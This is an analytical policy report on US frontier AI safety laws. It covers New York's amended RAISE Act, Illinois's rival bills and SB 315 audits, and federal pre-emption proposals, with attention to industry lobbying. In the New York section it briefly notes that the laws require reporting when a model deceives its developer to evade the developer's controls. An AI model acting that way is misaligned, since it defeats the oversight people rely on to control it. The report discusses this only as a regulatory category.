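Hochul also had her own reasons. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote in her approval memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards" do leave a lot for the attorney general and the courts to interpret. She also said she wanted a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states while the federal government did nothing.

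Both sides raised campaign money for Hochul. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her, and Bores co-hosted one that raised about $250,000. A super PAC funded partly by OpenAI's president was attacking Bores over the bill. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations have no effect on her decisions.

### The deal and the chapter amendments

The sponsors won back some of what the proposal had removed, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Companies would again have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days, and would have to report when they reasonably believed one had occurred. In their frameworks, companies would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while SB 53 requires them to describe only how they "approach" them. A new state office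 would oversee the law. The sponsors failed to save the ban on unsafe releases, the coverage based on training costs and the rule on distilled models.

Hochul signed the strict June text of the act on 19 December 2025, and the agreed changes followed as a chapter amendment. The Senate passed the amendment on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, so the stricter law may have been in force for about a week. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

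The table compares the June text with SB 53 and with the amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Provision | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| Independent audit | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
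| Theft of a model | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Companies covered | Those that spent over $100 million on training computation | Those that trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
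| Whistleblower protection | None in the act | Yes | None in the act |
| Power to write further rules | None | None for the office that receives incident reports | Department of Financial Services |

The amended act also adopted SB 53's narrower definition of an incident, which limits the value of the shorter deadline. For example, the June text would have required a developer to tell the state within 72 hours if a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and the theft increased the risk of critical harm. The amended act counts such a theft as an incident only once someone has died or been hurt as a result.

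The Public Press slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that companies now have to report only after a disaster. Both laws also require a report, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But the criticism is correct for theft of a model and loss of control over one.

The replacement text also strengthened the act in a few places. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and it added SB 53's requirements for public reports on new models and summaries of risks from internal use. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and pay for the new office.

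### How companies, critics and sponsors described the result

Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Both companies liked having similar rules in two large states. Their statements are weak evidence of what either company thought of the June text, because they came after the deal, when it was clear that the law would closely follow one the companies already had to obey.

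The Public Press called SB 53 an "industry-preferred law" and estimated that the provisions New York borrowed are about a 95% match for California's text. It considers the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. The RAISE Act's sponsors presented the outcome as a victory over the industry. Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the deal proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

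Both descriptions are partly right. The amended act was stricter than SB 53 on deadlines and repeat violations, but it lacked SB 53's whistleblower protection and was much weaker than the bill the legislature had passed six months earlier. Gounardes was more candid in January, when he told the Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that he intended to try again.

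The power to write further rules may be the sponsors' most valuable gain. The Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting and publication requirements without waiting for the legislature. From 2028, the new office must also publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law. How much the sponsors gain from this will depend on the department's head, whom the governor chooses.

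### Substitution by a governor

In New York the stricter rule had passed, and Hochul signed it before the weaker text replaced it, whereas in most of the earlier cases nobody knows whether the stricter rule would have passed. Hochul clearly proposed the weaker text to replace the stricter one, and she made her signature depend on it. It remains uncertain how far she was acting for the companies.

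The evidence of industry influence is substantial but indirect. Companies and trade groups had asked for a law closer to SB 53, some had spent heavily, and Hochul then proposed SB 53 almost word for word. If her proposal went beyond what Tech:NYC wanted, she wasn't just copying its requests, though investors such as Conway may have wanted more than Tech:NYC did. She may also have asked for more than she expected to get. For example, an opening offer of 15 days made 72 hours look like a concession, although the legislature had already voted for that limit.

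A governor can substitute a weaker rule without any company endorsing it in public. The companies needed a milder law that already existed elsewhere, and they had to persuade only the governor, who could veto the stricter bill. A test based on endorsements would miss most of this influence. What each company told the governor's office between June and December would be better evidence, including whether it asked for SB 53's text or only for particular changes. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and OpenAI's later praise don't show what either company asked for.

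The sponsors' choice depended on how likely they thought a veto was. If they thought the compromise was worth 30% as much as their own text, they should have refused it only if they thought Hochul was more than 30% likely to sign the original unchanged. People close to the talks had told Transformer in October that an outright veto was unlikely. But at that point Hochul could still expect to negotiate changes, and a governor who has demanded a complete rewrite is less likely to sign the original if legislators refuse.

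Nothing in the amended act prevents New York from strengthening it, so Gounardes and Bores could expect another chance to do so. Within months, Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI law with the independent audit requirement that both California and New York had dropped.

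## Frontier AI in Illinois: a liability shield against an audit requirement

Illinois senators introduced rival bills on frontier AI in February 2026. On 3 February, Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3261, which would have required safety plans, child protection and audits. The next day, Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters. Neither bill became law. In May, Edly-Allen put forward SB 315, a narrower bill that kept the audit requirement, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

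### How the liability shield worked

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applied to "critical harms". These were disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The AI also had to have contributed, either by helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

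A developer would not have been liable for such a disaster if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model.

Suppose a developer skips a test that any careful competitor would have run, but that its own protocol doesn't mention. A terrorist group then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 500 people. Ordinarily the families could sue for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444 they would have had to prove recklessness, which generally means the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. If the pathogen had harmed only 60 people, the shield would not have applied and proving negligence would have been enough. The bill therefore gave developers the most protection when the damage was greatest, and a reason to promise little in their protocols.

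Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low" because a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

The conditions were also easy to meet. A developer could skip the publications for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety code or by letting a federal agency test its models. The bill also treated a developer as complying if it followed another state's similar framework, and California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish one. A company such as OpenAI could probably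 have obtained the shield at almost no extra cost.

SB 3444 did not require anyone to publish anything. A developer that published neither the protocol nor the report would have lost the shield but faced no penalty. The only violation the bill defined was a false or misleading certification about an agreement with a federal agency, and it set no fine for that.

The bill would also have ceased to apply once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers, even weaker ones. Since the bill did little except create the shield, a federal law would have left developers without one unless Congress wrote another. The clause therefore makes more sense for a company that wanted a federal law to take over, perhaps with a similar shield, than for one that wanted only permanent immunity.

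### The April hearing and Anthropic's opposition

Cunningham sponsored SB 3444 and chaired the Senate subcommittee that heard both bills on 9 April. According to Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, SB 3444 was "an initiative of OpenAI".

OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified in favour. She warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework (Quartz, 2026). She also told the senators that Illinois, California and New York could help create a "de facto national direction of travel" by adopting similar laws (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Jarrett Catlin of TechNet was less welcoming to state laws of any kind, and said Illinois risked becoming a "compliance outlier" that companies might leave.

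Edly-Allen's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, was much stricter. It prohibited large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and required an outside audit every year. Companies with popular chatbots would have had to publish plans for protecting minors and report any death or injury of a child that resulted from such a risk. Munis reported that the bill would have made developers liable for harm to children, but its text only let the attorney general seek penalties for violations and gave families no new right to sue.

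The following week, Anthropic publicly opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was consistent with Anthropic's 2024 request that California rely on deterrence, which a liability shield would have undermined.

Anthropic opposed a shield that would have protected it too. But experts were already telling Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic risked little by opposing it and could embarrass a rival. Its support for SB 3261 is harder to explain as a low-risk gesture towards the public, because the bill's ban on unsafe releases resembled the kind of rule Anthropic had criticized in SB 1047. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or expected legislators to remove the ban, which they did.

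The press coverage was bad for OpenAI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called SB 3444 a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time". Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, had told the April hearing that polls showed most Illinoisans wanted AI regulation, especially to protect minors. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that two new polls in May found overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing.

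### OpenAI's explanation

In mid-May, Niedermeyer reversed OpenAI's apparent position in written testimony to the Senate. "We do not support the liability safe harbor," she wrote. She explained that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path towards national standards. She said the company had been "silent" about the safe harbor, and "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework". OpenAI endorsed SB 315 that same week.

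Some evidence supports this account. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California to harmonize its rules with "emerging global standards" and pointed to the European code, which it had just announced it would sign. SB 3444 offered developers the European route and a federal one, so it matched something OpenAI had wanted well before anyone criticized the bill.

But it's difficult to support SB 3444 while taking no view on the shield, because the shield was the only benefit the bill granted or withheld. Without it, the European and federal routes would have had no effect. OpenAI also had earlier chances to correct the record. When Wired asked about the bill in April, spokesperson Jamie Radice said that OpenAI supported "approaches like this". OpenAI didn't disown the shield then or in its statement to Munis a week later, and did so only after a month of criticism.

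OpenAI may have cared more about harmonization than about liability, and may have given up the shield readily once it became embarrassing. That would fit the 2025 letter and the delay. It is much less plausible that OpenAI promoted a bill without an opinion on its central provision. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, acknowledged that OpenAI might have gained a new appreciation of the stakes, or that its public affairs chief might be "simply reading the room".

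SB 3444 is still not a clear case of substitution, since a company can want a liability shield even when no stricter bill is pending. The two senators also introduced their bills within a day of each other, so SB 3444 was probably not a response to SB 3261, although OpenAI could have expected stricter legislation after New York.

### What SB 315 kept and what it dropped

Transformer describes SB 315 as a new version of SB 3261, but it also drew on another of Edly-Allen's bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* already had SB 315's title and its framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Digital Policy Alert, a floor amendment replaced the entire text of a seemingly unrelated January 2025 bill with Edly-Allen's.

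The table compares the two April bills with the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Provision | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | Optional, as a condition of the shield | Required, and must be adequate to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk | Required |
| Releasing a dangerous model | No ban | Banned if it poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk | No ban |
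| Children | No provisions | Plans and incident reports from large chatbot providers | No provisions |
| Independent audit | None | Every year | Every year from 2028 |
| Theft of a model | No duty to report | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours, but only if it leads to death or injury |
| Lawsuits by injured people | Blocked for most critical harms | No new right to sue | No new right to sue; existing rights remain |
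| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation; $50,000 for chatbot providers | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Effect of federal rules | Any overlapping rules end the Act | Attorney general may accept equivalent or stricter rules | State may accept equivalent or stricter rules, which must include audits |

SB 315 takes most of its duties from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, including the duties to publish a framework and report on new models. For the framework, it uses California's "approaches" wording rather than the stronger wording that New York's sponsors won.

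The main addition is an annual audit. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with these duties, including its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must describe any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

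If a company's framework commits it to test for help with biological weapons before every release, an auditor can find out whether it ran the tests, but a commitment only to take appropriate steps leaves little to check. SB 3261 would have required auditors to point out commitments too unclear to verify, and SB 315 does not. But SB 3261 would also have let the company keep the audit report to itself unless the attorney general asked for it.

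A compliance audit also can't establish that a model is safe. Wisor, who helped shape the law, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. The attorney general could have penalized that release under SB 3261, but it would not have broken any rule under SB 315.

Only the attorney general can seek the main penalties. The law creates no private right of action, but it does not affect "rights or remedies under existing law". The families in the pathogen example could therefore still bring a negligence suit, which SB 3444 would have prevented, and might be able to use a published audit as evidence.

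The audits and the duty to publish a framework begin on 1 January 2028, a year after SB 3261 would have taken effect. The delay matters more for the audits, which no other state requires, than for the frameworks, which California already requires from the same companies. But large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027 and pay for the law's administration.

### Objections to the audits and the final votes

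Industry opposition now focused on the audits. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a Senate committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) asked the House to remove the audits, or at least to first study whether anyone could perform them. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and NetChoice pointed out that none exist for frontier AI safety.

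This is a serious objection, and a bad audit could reassure people who ought to worry. It is stronger against audits of a model's safety than against audits of whether a company kept its published promises. NetChoice also attacked terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "severe emotional distress", which come from SB 3261 and don't appear in the law as passed.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, said startups with few or no lawyers would struggle to pay for audits. The audit requirement applies only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Kudon replied that $500 million would soon be a small sum in AI, and that smaller firms building on open models could still fall under the law's other duties. He also complained that the audits broke the principle that three states should follow the same framework.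 OpenAI was also citing the idea of a common standard in its support for the bill.

Senate Republican leader John Curran said nothing in the first draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then set out the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and protections for trade secrets. They also postponed the deadline to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) lists the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans as the sources of the amendments, but doesn't report who asked for which. Anthropic may have asked for the delay, or only for something like the trade secret protections.

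The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 on 21 May and sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments committee the next day. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records no committee vote on that bill. The House passed SB 315 unanimously on 27 May. A group linked to Leading the Future, the super PAC funded partly by OpenAI's president, then expressed support for SB 315, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. OpenAI's own endorsement is better evidence because it came before either chamber had voted.

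### Why the weaker bill failed

SB 3444 competed with stricter bills that were still pending. Edly-Allen could offer a text that two large states had already mostly adopted, so legislators who wanted a law had an alternative to OpenAI's bill. In Virginia, by contrast, the sponsor of the privacy law said nobody else was trying to write one.

Anthropic's opposition also meant that nobody could present the shield as what AI developers needed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that the technology lobby fought SB 315 without Anthropic and OpenAI. Once both companies had accepted audits, trade groups had a harder time arguing that the largest developers could not comply. OpenAI had already agreed to child safety audits in its joint ballot measure in California.

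The liability shield was unusually easy to criticize because most people understand without explanation why a company shouldn't escape liability for 100 deaths. Most would need an explanation of why a changed definition of a safety incident matters. When New York's negotiators removed an audit requirement, the change drew much less public attention.

It's impossible to say how much each of these mattered, and SB 3444 may never have had the votes. The governor is another likely reason the outcome differed from those in California and New York. Pritzker confirmed that he would sign SB 315 with the audits in it, so a company that had lost in the legislature could not turn to him for help.

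The defeat of the shield also drew attention away from the parts of SB 3261 that SB 315 left out, a ban on unsafe releases and protections for children. SB 315 looked strict next to SB 3444 even without them. Legislators were considering separate bills on chatbots and minors, which may explain why the protections for children were dropped. The public record doesn't show who wanted the ban removed. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that SB 315 reflected what legislators thought they could pass. If he is right, Edly-Allen and the Secure AI Project accepted a weaker rule for much the same reason Mactaggart did in California.

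OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed that weaker rule. Accusing either company of substitution would require evidence that it asked for the ban to be dropped or threatened to oppose the bill if the ban stayed. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had publicly supported SB 3261 while the ban was in it.

Their next positions may be more revealing, because Wisor wants outside experts to evaluate the models themselves and help judge when they are ready for release. In July, Lehane praised the Illinois audits as one of the essential elements of a common standard in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). He also warned states against "policy creep" and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

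## A federal frontier AI law and the fate of state rules

Illinois's audits are due to begin in 2028, but a federal law could cancel them before then. The White House and members of Congress have tried since 2025 to override state AI laws. Their early proposals offered little or no federal regulation in return, but the 2026 proposals would replace state frontier AI laws with federal duties, some of them stricter than the states'.

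### Overriding the states without a federal rule

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. State legislators, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court, and a state can decide to give up the money.

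The threat was still part of the reason Virginia legislators held back on AI bills in 2026, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous. Most states were less cautious. Six months after the order, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings.

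On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), describes the proposal as combining broad pre-emption of existing state AI laws with light regulation by existing agencies. In June the White House offered to support children's safety bills in exchange for a three-year block on state AI rules. The free-market legal foundation WLF (2026) concluded that pre-emption would need a compromise between the parties even with all three branches of government involved.

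If Congress overrides state AI laws without replacing them, the duties in those laws disappear, and a company that prefers no rule gets its first choice for as long as the override lasts. If Congress also passes a federal rule, the result depends on how that rule compares with the state laws it replaces.

A federal frontier AI law should be compared with the strictest state law. Unlike a state privacy law, a state frontier AI law also protects people in other states, because a developer that tests a model more carefully for California or Illinois also makes it safer for Texans. A federal law that only matched California's would therefore add little protection for anyone, and it would remove some if it overrode Illinois's audit requirement.

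### The June draft: a three-year ceiling

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft also covered incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

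In exchange, the draft would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal standards. The draft would also have pre-empted part of SB 942, California's labelling law.

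The word "federalized" seems to have confused people. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state frontier laws. But Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and pre-empting it. A federal audit requirement for developers would have replaced the Illinois one.

The three-year limit applied to pre-emption, not to the federal duties. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026 and the three years had started then, Illinois could have enforced its audits from about the end of 2029, two years late. That delay is a much smaller loss than permanent pre-emption, but it is still long in this field, since no state had a frontier AI law until September 2025.

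Safety groups immediately attacked the pre-emption clause. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was already running advertisements against pre-emption in Massachusetts, called it a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who had harshly criticized SB 3444 in Illinois, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal frontier framework anyone had proposed, but that the pre-emption clause as written made it worse than nothing.

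Trahan called the draft "an opening bid, not a final answer" in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Seven weeks later, she and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill.

### The FRONTIER Act: stronger duties and an ambiguous word

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, keeps only the frontier safety part of the draft. Its text, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years.

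A large developer is one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It must publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. These requirements would cover a start-up that had earned $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI development. The Illinois audit rule would not cover it, because that rule applies only above $500 million in annual revenue.

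Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organization. Unlike an Illinois auditor, it would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, not just whether the company kept its promises. It would recommend corrections, the company would have 14 days to answer, and the organization would then give a signed opinion on the answer. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

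The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, a power like none in any state frontier law. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

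The bill also treats the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident even if nobody has been hurt. California, New York and Illinois all require a death or injury first.

Other parts are more lenient than they look. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, and its developer expects it to bring $50 billion in benefits. Read literally, the test would let that model pass. The bill also protects licensed verifiers, but not developers, from lawsuits over a disaster unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The work might attract few firms without this protection, but it leaves careless verifiers with little risk of liability.

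Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. The bill doesn't define "new", and whether Illinois can keep its audits may depend on how that word is interpreted.

If "new" in the bill means later than the federal law, Illinois can keep its audit requirement, because the governor signed it in July 2026, but can't strengthen it. If "new" means additional to the federal duties, Illinois can keep only an audit that duplicates the federal one. The sponsors seem to have intended something broader than either reading, since they describe the clause in their summary as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A court would probably start from the bill's wording and might give the summary little weight.

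The clause is narrower than the June version in other ways. States could still apply general laws, so the families of people killed with an AI-made pathogen could sue a developer for negligence. States could also still protect minors, which should preserve California's chatbot law, SB 1119. They might also be able to ban the release of dangerous models, as New York's legislature tried to do, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or reporting duty. That would be odd under a bill meant to unify frontier rules, and a developer would certainly challenge the ban.

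Nat Purser had disliked the June draft but supported the new bill, calling it the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praising its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by then, but none had reached the floor.

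### The November outline: a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not yet released the full text. Her party had just won the House majority for the next Congress, so she had less need to offer to override stricter state laws.

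A federal floor still requires someone to decide which law is more protective. The Illinois audit covers only compliance, while the July bill would also require an assessment of the largest developers' precautions. A developer could argue that the federal rule is stricter and therefore preempts the Illinois one. The dispute might not matter much in practice, because SB 315 already lets Illinois accept equivalent or stricter federal rules if they include audits.

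| Proposal | Federal audit | Illinois's audit requirement | Could Illinois add to it later? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Blocked | Not for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Yes | Replaced for three years | After three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yearly compliance audit, plus a review of the largest developers' precautions | Replaced, if courts follow the sponsors' summary | No |
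| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Full text unpublished | Survives if more protective | Yes |

### The Senate draft and the superintelligence ban

Senate negotiators, led by majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, have discussed going further than the House. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

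This resembles the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, which Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed in 2024. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. The senators were still arguing about who would test the models, which would determine whether Illinois got anything better than its audits in return. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. No text is public, so nobody outside the talks can tell how broad the override would be.

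By the end of September the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold that a committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October the committee's top Democrat published her own framework for catastrophic risks, and on the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

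The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again urged a ban, according to Newsweek.

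The ban probably explains little of what companies have done so far, although a bill this strict makes audits look moderate and might lead a company to endorse a milder law to head it off. Few people would give the bill the 30% chance at which the firm in the worked example starts to back a weaker rule, and OpenAI published its federal blueprint three months before Sanders and Casar introduced the ban. The growing number of state laws is a more plausible source of pressure.

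### What the companies have asked for

In March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its AI plans, OpenAI and Google urged the federal government to override state rules on frontier models. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government alongside the override. OpenAI's position has since changed considerably.

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for mandatory federal rules. It would write the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states, according to a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. In the blueprint OpenAI also rejected a blanket safe harbor from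 liability, a few weeks after disowning the one in SB 3444.

The Institute for Security and Technology was mainly worried about timing. Congress can cancel state laws on the day it passes a bill, but the tests and qualified assessors that the blueprint relies on don't exist yet, so there might be no working rule for some time. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this problem. It gives officials 180 days to write the main regulations, and Section 9 doesn't delay pre-emption until they are written.

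Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism", states pass matching laws and Congress later adopts the common standard. The effect depends on whether states keep raising that standard or only copy it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane seemed to want them only to copy it when he warned states about "policy creep" in July 2026. He also called the Obernolte-Trahan proposal "a productive step forward". On 9 September he wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place" and that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acts.

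He backed this by endorsing four California bills, some of which OpenAI had not endorsed before. They were SB 1119, on children's chatbots; SB 813, which would set up a process for approving independent assessors of AI risk; AB 1405, which would regulate AI auditors; and AB 1864, which would make gene-synthesis companies screen orders. The California legislature had already passed all four. He also supported independent audits in a bill pending in Massachusetts, where an endorsement could still affect the text.

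The Next Web argued in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would change little for OpenAI but burden smaller competitors. The point about OpenAI is fair, and it also applies to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. The point about competitors is weaker, because Lehane asked Congress to exempt start-ups and small developers. Neither of his statements from the summer and autumn settles whether OpenAI would accept a federal floor.

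Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2025 that a ten-year ban on state laws was too blunt when AI was changing so fast. A year later, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a federal testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This proposal is stricter than OpenAI's on the most important point. Anthropic may believe that the risks require it. It may also expect to pass the tests more easily than its competitors, which would make the regime good for business, as the 2009 carbon bill was for Alcoa.

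Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a federal agency license the most capable models, which is closer to the Senate draft than to the White House framework. Meta has lobbied for pre-emption of state AI laws, including during the negotiations over children's safety. Google, Meta and Microsoft are less specific in public than OpenAI and Anthropic about which federal duties they would accept in exchange for pre-emption.

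### CCIA's $600 billion

The trade group CCIA, to which Meta belongs, has made the most detailed economic case for a single rulebook. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

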